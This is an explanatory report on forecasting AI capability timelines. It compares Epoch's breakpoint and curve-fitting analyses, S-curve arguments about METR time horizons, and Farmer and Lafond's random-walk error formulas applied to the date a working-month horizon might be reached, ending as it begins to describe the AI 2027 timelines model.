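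### A bend in 2024 or a steady acceleration?

If the doubling time gets shorter as the window shrinks, growth could be faster than exponential, or it could have changed once from one constant rate to a faster one. These possibilities lead to different forecasts, because the doubling time would keep shrinking only in the first case.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looked for a single change in the growth rate of the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, it kept the 17 that had set a new record. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint, and chose the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, a speed-up of 85% that Epoch rounds to 90%.

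A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch also used two standard scores that penalise extra parameters. The bent line did better on one score in 90% of resampled data sets and on the other in about 80%. The date and size of the change are much less certain. Epoch's 90% intervals are March 2023 to August 2024 for the date and 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up. A similar analysis of METR's horizons found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. Epoch did not compare the bent line with a smooth accelerating curve.

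A later report, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), tried eight formulas, ranging from one straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch fitted each formula to the data up to a certain date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. This is a fairer test than checking how closely a curve matches the points used to fit it, because a flexible curve can follow the noise in old data and then forecast badly.

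On the first three measures, two separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem in steps before they answer, and OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Reasoning models started higher than the others and improved two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up, but Epoch might have missed one because the benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did speed up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models by rewarding correct ones.

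Since the change, the index has risen in close to a straight line. With data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI puts the slope at 14 points a year for reasoning models, against 6 for non-reasoning models. The line predicts about 165 points for early September, with a 90% prediction interval of 162 to 171. GPT-6 Astra, released that month and not part of the fit, scored 167. The public data therefore fit a single increase in slope in 2024 better than a rate that keeps rising. METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's own index has nearly doubled since October 2025 is evidence for a rate that keeps rising. According to Globaia, an organisation that summarises METR's assessment, METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's own mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models. If so, the slope in the public data could increase again once those models are released.

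None of Epoch's eight formulas has a ceiling. The comparison can help a forecaster choose between steady and accelerating growth, but it leaves out the possibility that progress has begun to level off.

### The case for an S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued for that possibility in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint dated 9 February 2026. They fitted a logistic curve to the 50% horizons in METR's old-suite results for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had reported that such a curve put the inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues' fit put it on 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint. They considered both a plateau and exponential growth plausible, and said they aimed to show how fragile the existing forecasts were.

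The comparison uses each curve's mean squared error, which is the squared gap in minutes between the curve and each measured horizon, averaged over the models. The last column gives the square root of that error, which is the size of a typical miss in minutes. The three "components" curves multiply a base ability by a reasoning ability.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
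| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| S-curve components | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Flexible (spline) components | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Exponential components | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single S-curve has by far the lowest error, but the comparison is unfair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the S-curve's parameters to minimise this same error, whereas METR minimised squared error on the logarithms of the horizons, and the components curves were fitted to maximise the likelihood of the models' passes and failures on individual tasks. The exponential components curve, in the last row, becomes METR's exponential when its reasoning term is set to zero. Its error is eight times larger than that of METR's exponential, which would be impossible if both had been fitted in the same way.

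Squared error in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. Missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by 10% adds 188 squared minutes to the total, while missing GPT-4's 5.4 minutes by a factor of ten, with a prediction of about half a minute, adds only 23. If the error is measured on logarithms instead, the tenfold miss counts nearly 600 times as much as the 10% miss. The single S-curve does predict about half a minute for GPT-4, and it predicts around a thousandth of a second for GPT-2, which METR measured at two seconds. These misses add almost nothing to the curve's squared error in minutes, because even GPT-2's entire horizon is only a thirtieth of a minute.

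Least squares works best when errors are about the same size at every point, in the units used for the fit. METR's errors are roughly equal as ratios, not in minutes. On the old tasks, its interval for GPT-4 ran from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes and its interval for GPT-5 from 68 to 281. Both run from about half the estimate to double, but GPT-5's is 27 times as wide in minutes. The logarithmic error therefore suits these data better. A forecaster who thinks the GPT-2 era is irrelevant can drop the early models and still use logarithms, rather than keep those models and measure error in minutes, which hides how badly the curve fits them.

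### When S-curves multiply

Ge and colleagues have a second argument that does not depend on the single S-curve. Progress may come from several technologies, each of which levels off, while their combined effect looks exponential for a time. In their model,

horizon = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d)),

where b is base ability and r is reasoning ability, both logistic functions of the release date d, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their scale. For a model without reasoning, r is zero. The fit puts the inflection in base ability at 21 November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning models, and the inflection in reasoning at 6 June 2026. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levels off.

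To show how such a product behaves, they prove a theorem about a simpler one. Take n logistic curves whose inflections are α units of time apart, with α at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − nα), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Before time 0, f grows like e^(nx), to within a factor of five. Between 0 and the last inflection, f is roughly exp(−(α/2)(n − x/α)²), which still rises quickly, though its growth rate falls. After the last inflection, f stays between 1/4 and 1.

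The growth rate of a product of logistic curves is the sum of the curves' growth rates. A logistic curve σ grows at the rate 1 − σ, which is close to 1 long before its inflection and close to 0 long after. While n curves are still in their early phase, the total rate is about n, and it drops by about 1 as each curve passes its inflection. For example, if three curves have inflections in years 4, 8 and 12, the product doubles about every 3 months at first, every 4 months after year 4, and every 8 months after year 8, then levels off after year 12.

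In this simplified product the growth rate can only fall, so the curve bends downwards throughout on a logarithmic axis, whereas METR's series has bent upwards since 2024. The theorem therefore explains how an apparently exponential trend could fade, but not the recent acceleration. The fitted model can reproduce that acceleration because of the 1 inside its brackets. While reasoning is weak, the bracket stays near 1 and adds no growth. When reasoning improves, the bracket adds a burst of growth on top of any from base ability.

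A trend can also stay exponential indefinitely if new technologies keep arriving. If a technology that eventually multiplies horizons by ten arrives every two years, long-run growth is tenfold every two years, even though each technology's contribution levels off. Ge and colleagues accept this and conclude that forecasting AI depends on whether another advance as large as reasoning will follow, which is a question for people who know the field. But they also mention that developers could split base and reasoning ability further, into data, training methods and network design, and a steady supply of small advances in these would have the same effect as an occasional large one.

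### Testing the ceiling

The single S-curve predicts that no horizon will exceed its ceiling, so a later model with a longer horizon would contradict it. The preprint doesn't give the ceiling, but it can be estimated by fitting the formula to the old-suite horizons that Epoch AI lists for these models. With the inflection held at 6 June 2025, the ceiling is about 210 minutes, or three and a half hours. The mean squared error is close to the published 27, so this must be very nearly the same curve.

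| Model | Tasks | 50% horizon | Multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | old | 4 h 49 min | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | new | 11 h 59 min | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, private tasks only | new | 7 h 11 min | 2.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | new | at least 16 h | at least 4.6 |

Opus 4.5 gives the cleanest comparison because METR measured it on the tasks used for the S-curve. It came out five days after the last of the 15 models, when the curve was at about 163 minutes. METR estimated its horizon at 289 minutes and published that figure in December 2025, before the date of the preprint. But the 95% interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, which includes the curve's ceiling, so this result alone doesn't refute the curve.

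METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the preprint's date. The change of tasks explains only a small part of the excess. Raising the ceiling by 55%, the largest increase that the new tasks gave any recent model, puts it at about 5 hours 25 minutes, still well below Opus 4.6's 12 hours. Each downward correction in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), applied alone, also leaves the central estimate for Opus 4.6 above the raised ceiling. The lowest of these estimates, the 7 hours 11 minutes in the table, comes from leaving out the public tasks. Opus 4.6 would fall below the raised ceiling only if several corrections were combined, or with the most extreme allowance for noisy task lengths that METR can't rule out. Mythos Preview is even further above the ceiling.

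The S-curve with a ceiling of three and a half hours is therefore almost certainly wrong. A later plateau remains possible, because each new record rules out only the ceilings below it and provides very little evidence about much higher ones. For example, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours would be only 1.6% below an exponential at 16 hours, a gap too small for any existing measurement to detect.

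The two-part model has been tested less, because it matches METR's trend until July 2026. The Epoch index was still on its straight line in September, which is slight evidence against an immediate plateau, but two months of data would not show a gradual one. *METR Time Horizons* also predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, but for a different reason. Developers have been rapidly increasing the computing power they use for reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models, and they cannot keep raising its share of the total once that share is large. Growth would then return to a slower exponential, without a ceiling.

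### Plateaus in other technologies

The AI data cannot rule a plateau in or out, but the history of other technologies gives a rough idea of how common plateaus are. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) examines eleven series, including the fuel efficiency of farm tractors, the land speed record and the span of the longest bridge. It counts 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 21. The land speed record stalled three times, for 12 years from 1909, 24 years from 1939 and 27 years from 1970.

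The 23 periods of 20 years add up to 460 years of progress, with about one plateau every 25 years. At that rate, the chance that a plateau in AI begins within any two years would be 7 or 8%. This figure is very crude. AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye, without statistical tests. It took its series from a book of case studies and its own earlier research on sudden jumps in technology, so the series are not a random sample. Several of them plot only record performances, so they stay flat between records even when the underlying technology is improving.

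The risk of a plateau may also depend on how far a technology has come instead of how many years have passed. Lasers raised the greatest intensity of artificial light by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, and then progress stopped for 19. AI time horizons grew by about four and a half orders of magnitude in seven years, from GPT-2's two seconds to Mythos Preview's 16 hours. Tractors and bridges never improved nearly that fast. If plateaus come after a certain amount of progress, a yearly risk estimated from slower technologies will be too low for AI.

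AI Impacts suggests several causes for plateaus, including physical limits, regulation, changes in prices and the diversion of research, as happened in several series during the Second World War. Slower investment could flatten the AI trend in the same way. Another explanation is that engineers improve a basic design until they have the best possible version, and progress then stops until someone introduces a new design. This resembles the stacked S-curves of Ge and colleagues. If so, plateaus are often temporary, but they can still ruin a forecast of a date. If progress stalls one doubling short of the threshold, extrapolating at METR's recent exponential rates would put the crossing a few months away, but the average plateau in these series lasted two decades.

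## How far performance strays from the trend

Performance in a given year can be well above or below a trend even when the trend keeps its slope. A forecaster therefore draws a band around the extended line to show how large the error could plausibly be. The width of the band depends on whether the effect of an unusually good or bad year lasts.

### A fixed line or a random walk

Let y be the natural logarithm of a technology's performance or price. In the fixed-line model,

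y(t) = a + μt + e(t),

where μ is the slope and e(t) is a random departure that is independent from year to year. In a random walk with drift,

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Here each year's value is the previous year's value plus the drift μ and a random shock n(t). The drift is the average yearly change, and the volatility K is the standard deviation of the shocks.

Suppose a technology's performance normally doubles every year and is now 100, exactly on trend. Next year a breakthrough lifts it to 300 instead of 200. The fixed-line forecast for the year after is still 400, because the breakthrough counts as a one-off departure from the trend. The random-walk forecast is 600, because under that model performance stays 50% above the old trend until other shocks move it.

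If the forecaster knew the slope exactly, the forecast band around a fixed line would be as wide twenty years ahead as one year ahead. In a random walk, shocks accumulate, so the band widens. Independent shocks partly cancel, so its width grows only with the square root of time. On a logarithmic axis, the band is four times as wide after 16 years as after one.

In practice the forecaster has to estimate the slope, which widens the band in both models. But if the data come from a random walk, a fitted line makes the slope look much more certain than it is, because ordinary regression treats every point as separate evidence even though neighbouring points share most of their past shocks. The table shows the effect for a forecaster with 38 yearly prices from a random walk with a volatility of 0.24. The entries are typical error factors, so 1.5 means the price could easily be the forecast multiplied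 or divided by 1.5.

| Years ahead | Band from a fitted line | Band from the random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 3.9 |

The fitted line's band is slightly too wide for next year's price, because the line makes no special use of the latest price. The band is far too narrow for the price in 20 years.

A random walk is a plausible model of technology because engineers build on what they already have, so an advance this year raises the starting point for next year. A brief shortage that pushes up a price for one year fits the fixed line better. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially for the near future. Most of their series were too short for standard statistical tests to distinguish the two models, so their evidence for the random walk is mainly its forecasting accuracy.

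AI benchmarks offer some weaker evidence. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares ways of predicting the next period's benchmark results from earlier ones. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, repeating the latest value gave an average error 45% smaller than using the mean of all past values. This is expected when scores are rising, because the mean of past scores lags behind the current level. With monthly data, every method that modelled the trajectory did better than repeating the latest value. Those methods included straight-line extrapolation, so the results support using recent data and a trend but do not settle which kind of noise AI progress has.

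### Deriving the expected error

Farmer and Lafond worked out how large the errors of a random-walk forecast should be. The forecaster has m past yearly changes and wants to predict t years ahead. The estimated drift is the average of the past changes, and because all the intermediate values cancel, it depends only on the two ends of the record:

estimated drift = (latest y − first y) / m.

The forecast is the latest value plus t times the estimated drift. What actually happens is the latest value plus t times the true drift plus t new shocks. Subtracting one from the other gives

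error = t × (true drift − estimated drift) + sum of the next t shocks.

Each new shock has variance K², so the sum of t independent shocks has variance tK². The estimated drift is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m, and multiplying the drift by t multiplies its variance by t². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up:

expected squared error = K² × (t + t²/m).

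The term t comes from accumulated shocks and would remain even with an endless record. The term t²/m comes from the error in the estimated slope. The two terms are equal when the forecast period is as long as the record, and for longer forecasts the slope term is larger.

The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same m changes. In a short record the estimate is sometimes much too low, and an ordinary error then looks enormous in comparison. If the shocks follow a normal distribution, this raises the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated volatility, by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). The result is

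expected (error / estimated K)² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (t + t²/m).

The extra factor is 2 for a record of five changes and 1.06 for a record of 37.

### Transistors and DNA sequencing

Farmer and Lafond's data include 38 years of transistor prices, which gives 37 yearly changes. The drift is −0.50, a fall of about 39% a year, and the volatility is 0.24. Over five years, the forecast is a fall by a factor of e^2.5, or about 12. For the error, t + t²/m is 5 + 25/37, or 5.68, and multiplying by 36/34 gives 6.01. The square root of this is 2.45, which multiplied by the volatility gives 0.59. Because y is a logarithm, the forecast is typically off by a factor of e^0.59, or about 1.8.

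The cost of DNA sequencing fell faster and less steadily. Its drift is −0.84, which is a fall of about 57% a year, and its volatility is 0.83, both based on only 12 yearly changes.

| | Transistors | DNA sequencing |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast fall over five years | 12-fold | 67-fold |
| Accumulated shocks, t | 5 | 5 |
| Slope error, t²/m | 0.68 | 2.08 |
| Factor for estimating K | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| Typical error factor | 1.8 | 11 |
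| Typical error factor with autocorrelation of 0.63 | 2.2 | 24 |

The typical error factor is 11 for the DNA forecast and 1.8 for the transistor forecast, mostly because DNA's volatility is higher. With the transistors' volatility, the DNA forecast would have a typical error factor of about 2, even with its shorter record.

Without autocorrelation, the 95% range for transistor prices after five years is a fall of between 4-fold and 39-fold. For DNA sequencing, the range runs from a cost that nearly doubles to one that falls about 8,600-fold. The central forecast for sequencing, a 67-fold fall, is the largest in the table but also the least reliable, so reporting it without the range would be misleading.

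The last row of the table allows for autocorrelation, which here means that a better-than-average year tends to be followed by another. In Farmer and Lafond's version, a fraction θ of each year's shock carries over into the next year. The bracket t + t²/m then becomes

[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (t + t²/m)] / (1 + θ²).

With their preferred θ of 0.63, each shock eventually has 1.63 times its initial effect, and over long periods the squared error nearly doubles. This matters little for transistors, but it raises the typical error factor for DNA sequencing from 11 to 24. The formula is only approximate for a record as short as DNA sequencing's, which has 12 changes.

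### Testing the formula on past prices

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts, in which they forecast from a past year using only the data available by then. They used costs or prices for 53 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and household appliances. Each forecast relied on the five most recent yearly changes, which left more years to test against. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. They divided each error by the estimated volatility so they could pool slow technologies with fast ones.

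The squared errors grew with time at about the rate the formula predicts, but they were roughly twice as large as it predicts when it ignores autocorrelation. Setting the autocorrelation parameter θ to 0.63 removed the discrepancy for forecasts at almost every distance ahead, and the spread of errors then matched the predicted distribution too. But that value was chosen because it fitted the errors. Estimates of θ from the individual price series had a weighted average of only 0.25, which statistical tests rejected. The 0.63 may therefore also reflect other things the model leaves out, such as changes in the trend.

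Forecast errors shrank steadily as the record grew from 4 to 16 yearly changes, by about as much as they should if drift and volatility stay constant. This is a reason to use all the available data, although fewer than a third of the technologies had enough years to test records with more than 16 changes.

Progress was slightly slower than the long-range forecasts predicted. Up to 11 years ahead, this optimistic bias was too small to distinguish from chance. Beyond 11 years there was some evidence of bias, but it came from fewer technologies.

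Farmer and Lafond's choice of technologies probably makes the method look better than it is. They started with 66 and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. They judged this from each complete series, so they knew which technologies had kept improving, which a forecaster at the time would not have known. They had also collected whatever data they could find, and a technology that failed early is less likely to have left a long price record. The forecasts were still somewhat optimistic after this selection, which suggests that the bias for technologies in general could be larger.

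The 6,391 forecasts are also much weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be. Forecasts from neighbouring years overlap, and long series supply far more forecasts than short ones. By the formula for counting forecasts, US milk, with 79 years of prices, accounts for 1,270, a fifth of the total, while DNA sequencing accounts for 28. To account for the overlap, Farmer and Lafond compared the errors with those from thousands of simulated data sets of the same shape. They also report that giving every technology equal weight did not change the results qualitatively.

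They also found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable. Across the 53, a straight line relates the two quantities well (R² = 0.87):

volatility = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly rate of improvement.

They had not expected this relationship and could only suggest explanations. Investors may have to accept more risk for faster progress, or fast progress may amplify fluctuations. The evidence for fast-improving technologies is limited, because only five improved at a rate above 0.12 a year: transistors, memory chips, hard drives, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. Transistors were much steadier than the line implies, and DNA sequencing was more erratic.

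### What carries over to AI

Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts of costs and prices, including the price of solar panels, but not of performance. The AI series also improve faster than anything in their data. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by a factor of about 2.3 a year, while METR's time horizons have grown 3.6-fold a year since 2019.

Forecasters who extend METR's chart usually use the fixed-line model. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time, calculated by resampling tasks and attempts. That range means growth of between 8-fold and 21-fold over two years. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of AI coding agents, fits the same kind of line but resamples the models, and notes that its bands leave out the uncertainty in METR's tasks. Neither method adds new shocks after the last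 data point. According to METR's paper, most of its uncertainty about the future comes from possible changes to the trend and from the gap between its tasks and real work, which its calculation doesn't include.

A random walk gives a much wider band, largely because the AI record is so short. METR has measured more than 20 models, but the estimate of the random walk's drift depends only on the first and last values. The models in between help only to estimate the volatility. The precision of the drift estimate therefore depends on the length of the record, which is about seven years from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6 and only about two for the fit that starts in 2024. With a two-year record, the error from the estimated drift is already as large as the accumulated shocks two years ahead.

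The volatility is harder to estimate, but one option is to use Farmer and Lafond's relationship between speed and volatility. At METR's long-run rate of growth, their straight line gives a volatility of about 1.0, while a curve they fitted to the logarithms of the same data gives about 0.6. The two fits are similar within their sample but diverge here because METR's rate is well beyond it. With seven years of data, the typical error factor two years ahead is 4.9 for the higher volatility and 2.6 for the lower one. The long-run trend puts the 50% horizon at 160 hours in February 2028. A typical error in either direction would give a range of roughly 33 to 780 hours with the higher volatility, or 60 to 420 with the lower. These figures are rough, but even the narrower range is wider than METR's 95% interval for the slope would imply.

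The other option is to estimate the volatility from METR's own values, which come at irregular intervals. In a random walk, the variance of a change is proportional to the time it covers, so a forecaster has to adjust each change for the gap between releases. But measurement error does not shrink with the gap. Suppose the true volatility is 0.6 a year, two models come out two months apart, and each measured horizon is typically off by a factor of 1.4. Most of the measured difference between the models will be measurement error. Scaling such differences up to a full year would give a volatility of about 1.35, more than twice the true value. The real distortion is probably smaller, because METR's errors are highly correlated between models and partly cancel in a comparison.

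Some of the unevenness in METR's series may come from the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in its time scale, where a modest gain in ability produces a large jump in the horizon. Some may also come from the change of slope in 2024. How a forecaster treats that change matters more than any refinement of the formula. Treating it as noise gives a wide band around the old trend, while treating it as a new trend gives a steeper line with much less scatter.

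### Records and bursts

Prices in Farmer and Lafond's data could go up as well as down, but a frontier series contains only records, so it can never get worse. A disappointing year shows up as a flat stretch or as no new point at all, which hides part of the volatility. Keeping only records also favours models that were lucky in testing. If three models are equally good and the errors in their measured horizons are independent and typically a factor of 1.4, the model with the longest measured horizon will look about 1.35 times better than it is. Progress then seems to pause because the next model has to beat an inflated record.

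Frontier series in other technologies tend to move in jumps. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, examined 29 capabilities of electronic components, such as the clock speed of memory chips. They tracked the 99th percentile of each year's products, or the 1st where lower is better, and kept the best value up to that date. They counted an advance as substantial if the capability improved by more than about 26% since the previous observation. Most episodes of substantial advance (78%) lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year supplied an average of 79% of the total gain, compared with a third under steady growth. The 79% is partly a result of the method, because every window starts with a year chosen for its large gain. They also tried to predict the advances in a larger set of 204 capabilities. Adding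 data on competition between manufacturers and the range of products on sale did not make the forecasts more accurate than those based on the frontier's own history.

Jumps alone would not make a long-range forecast much less accurate. When Farmer and Lafond simulated random walks with occasional very large shocks, errors grew mainly in short-range forecasts, because independent jumps average out over many years much as small steps do. Long-range forecasts are at greater risk if jumps come in clusters, so that fast periods and stalls tend to last.

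Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, found clusters of this kind in nine fields, from superconductors to Formula 1 racing. Their AI data cover 10,439 algorithms on 385 tasks. In every field, the longer a task had gone without a new record, the longer the wait for the next one tended to be. This also made the number of records harder to predict. The typical deviation from the expected number of records grew roughly in proportion to that number, whereas it would grow at most with the square root if records arrived independently. Four times as many records therefore meant about four times the deviation, rather than at most twice.

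It is unclear how far this applies to a chart like METR's. Yin and Wang measured time in attempts instead of years, and they counted records regardless of the size of each improvement. Lasting differences between easy and hard tasks could also produce some of the pattern, since a task on which progress is always slow will have long waits before and after any given attempt. Farmer and Lafond looked for errors that grow faster than a random walk predicts and found no strong sign of them in prices. If AI progress does cluster over calendar time as it does over attempts, the band should widen from the start in proportion to the number of years ahead, and more years of data would narrow it less than the formula suggests.

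## From uncertain performance to an uncertain date

A forecast band gives a range of performance for each date. To turn it into a range of dates for a given level, a forecaster draws a horizontal line at the threshold and reads off where the line enters the band and where it leaves. When the trend is straight on a logarithmic axis, the result is roughly

error in the date = error in log performance / slope.

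The error in the date equals the error in performance, measured in doublings, multiplied by the doubling time. An error of a factor of three, or about 1.6 doublings, moves the date by about six months for a technology that doubles every four months, but by 22 years for one that improves by 5% a year.

When performance grows fast, even a large measurement error shifts the forecast date only a little. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* argues that in under a decade, AI agents will be able to do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks, even if its measured horizons are wrong by a factor of ten. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so at seven months per doubling, an error of that size would shift the date by a little under two years.

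*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives an example with a slower trend, for tasks that a model has to answer without writing out any reasoning. A forecast from data up to April 2026 put the horizon on these tasks at 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade, which implies a doubling about once a year. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. That is two to six times the level forecast for 2028, and the model came out about three years before the date forecast for 30 minutes.

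### When a random walk first reaches the threshold

The rule can be made exact for a random walk with a known drift. Let L be the natural logarithm of the ratio between the threshold and the present level, μ the drift and K the volatility. If the walk moves in many small steps, the time until it first reaches the threshold follows a distribution called the inverse Gaussian, with

mean = L/μ and variance = LK²/μ³.

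The mean is the date when the trend line crosses the threshold. By that date, accumulated shocks have a standard deviation of K√(L/μ). Dividing this by the slope μ gives the square root of the variance above, so the rule of thumb and the exact formula agree.

The table applies the formula to a hundredfold fall in price, using Farmer and Lafond's figures for transistors and DNA sequencing. The third row is a hypothetical technology that improves by 5% a year, with the volatility that their straight-line relationship predicts for that rate.

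| Technology | Drift | Volatility | Mean wait | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 9.2 years | 1.5 years |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 5.5 years | 2.3 years |
| Slow technology | 0.05 | 0.058 | 92 years | 11 years |

The slow technology's error is by far the largest of the three when measured in years, but the smallest as a share of the wait, because slow technologies tend to be steady.

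The distribution has a long tail on the late side, because an expected wait of five years can turn out at most five years shorter but any amount longer. The most likely date and the median therefore both come before the mean.

A first crossing also differs from being past the threshold on a given date. A price can fall below the threshold and then rise back above it, so the chance that it has crossed by some date is higher than the chance that it is below the threshold on that date. Records cannot get worse, so a chart of records can cross the threshold only once.

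### Why there may be no latest date

The formula above treats the drift as known, but the forecaster has to estimate it. Calculating a date then means dividing by an uncertain number, so if the drift could plausibly be zero, the wait could plausibly be infinite.

Fieller's theorem, named after the British statistician Edgar Fieller, gives a confidence interval for a ratio of two estimates. Applied to a chart, it keeps every date at which the threshold lies inside the forecast band. With the random-walk error formula from the previous section, a wait of t years stays in the 95% range if

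(L − μt)² ≤ 1.96² × K² × (t + t²/m),

where μ is now the estimated drift and m the number of past yearly changes. For large t, both sides grow with t². The left side eventually overtakes the right for good, and so produces a latest date, only if

μ > 1.96 × K/√m.

K/√m is the standard error of the drift, so the condition is that the slope differs from zero by a statistically significant amount. Otherwise the band widens faster than the trend line rises, and the threshold never leaves the band.

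The next table shows the range of dates for the same hundredfold fall in price. The last two rows use DNA sequencing's drift and volatility but a hypothetical, shorter record.

| Record | Central wait | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors, 37 changes | 9.2 years | 6.6 to 13 years |
| DNA sequencing, 12 changes | 5.5 years | 2.3 to 19 years |
| DNA sequencing, 4 changes | 5.5 years | 2.1 to 234 years |
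| DNA sequencing, 3 changes | 5.5 years | 2.0 years to no limit |

The latest date ranges from 19 years to infinity depending on the length of the record, while the earliest barely changes. These ranges were also calculated as if the volatility were known, so the true ranges for three or four changes would be wider still. A forecast of "5.5 years, give or take three" would not show any of this. An average of simulated dates is no better, because a few runs with a slope near zero take centuries and dominate the average. The median and other percentiles don't have this problem.

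### A working month, as an illustration

The same arithmetic can give a date for an AI system with a 50% time horizon of a working month, which METR counts as 167 hours. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more. Going from 16 to 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings. METR fitted a doubling time of 89 days to models released since 2024, and at that rate the 3.4 doublings would take about 300 days, until January 2027. They would take about 440 days, until June 2027, at the 131-day doubling time fitted to models released since 2023, and about 665 days, until January 2028, at the 196.5-day doubling time fitted to models released since 2019. All three dates are earlier than the range of mid-2028 to mid-2031 that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gave in 2025 for the same threshold.

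The starting value is also very uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and the middle wait is about 560 days from the low end but 210 from the high end. The model's true horizon may also have been well above 16 hours, since the task suite could not measure longer ones reliably. The working week reported for recent models on METR's November tasks would be a newer starting point. If it means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, two doublings remain, and the wait from November 2026 is about 180, 270 or 405 days, depending on the doubling time.

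These waits assume that the trend continues exactly. The next table returns to the 16-hour start and adds random-walk shocks and an uncertain drift, using the two rough volatilities from the previous section. It uses the same volatilities for all three fits, although Farmer and Lafond's relationship suggests that the steeper fits would have higher ones.

| Fit since | Record | Central wait | 95% range, volatility 0.6 | 95% range, volatility 1.0 |
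|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 years | 300 days | 6 months to 1.5 years | 4 months to 2.4 years |
| 2023 | 3 years | 440 days | 8 months to 2.5 years | 6 months to 4.8 years |
| 2019 | 7 years | 665 days | 11 months to 4.2 years | 7 months to 8.3 years |

The 2019 fit has the longest record but the widest range of dates, because its slope is the shallowest. The chance of having crossed a level by a given date is higher than the chance of being above it on that date. If the 131-day slope is exact and the volatility is 1.0, a random walk has a 50% chance of being above 167 hours after 440 days, and a 59% chance of having been above it at some point by then.

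### Where to put the threshold

So far the threshold has been a fixed number of hours, but nobody knows the right number for a question such as when AI will be able to do a software engineer's job. Moving the threshold from one month of work to ten years, at 2,000 working hours a year, adds 6.9 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, this delays the forecast date by about two and a half years, more than twice the gap between the shortest and longest of the three waits above.

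Some of the uncertainty in the date comes from the required reliability. METR's 2025 paper found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so requiring 80% success moves the forecast back nine to eleven months if horizons double every 131 days. The choice of human matters even more. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a piece of software's maintainers to fix the same problems. A month of a maintainer's work could therefore correspond to 5 to 18 months on METR's scale, which would move the forecast back another ten to eighteen months.

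The wording of the question can matter more than any of this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines. Different framings of a single definition moved the answers by 10 to 15 years. Further measurements of AI models would reduce uncertainty about the slope, but not about what the question means.

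### The AI 2027 timelines model

The best-known attempt to put a distribution on the threshold comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In the scenario, AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) provides the supporting model, which estimates when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder". The paper defines this as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times faster. In addition, 5% of the company's computing power must be enough to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as the company has research engineers.

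Their simpler model extends METR's chart. Each run of the simulation draws a value for every uncertain input, continues the 80% time horizon until it reaches that run's threshold, and records the date.

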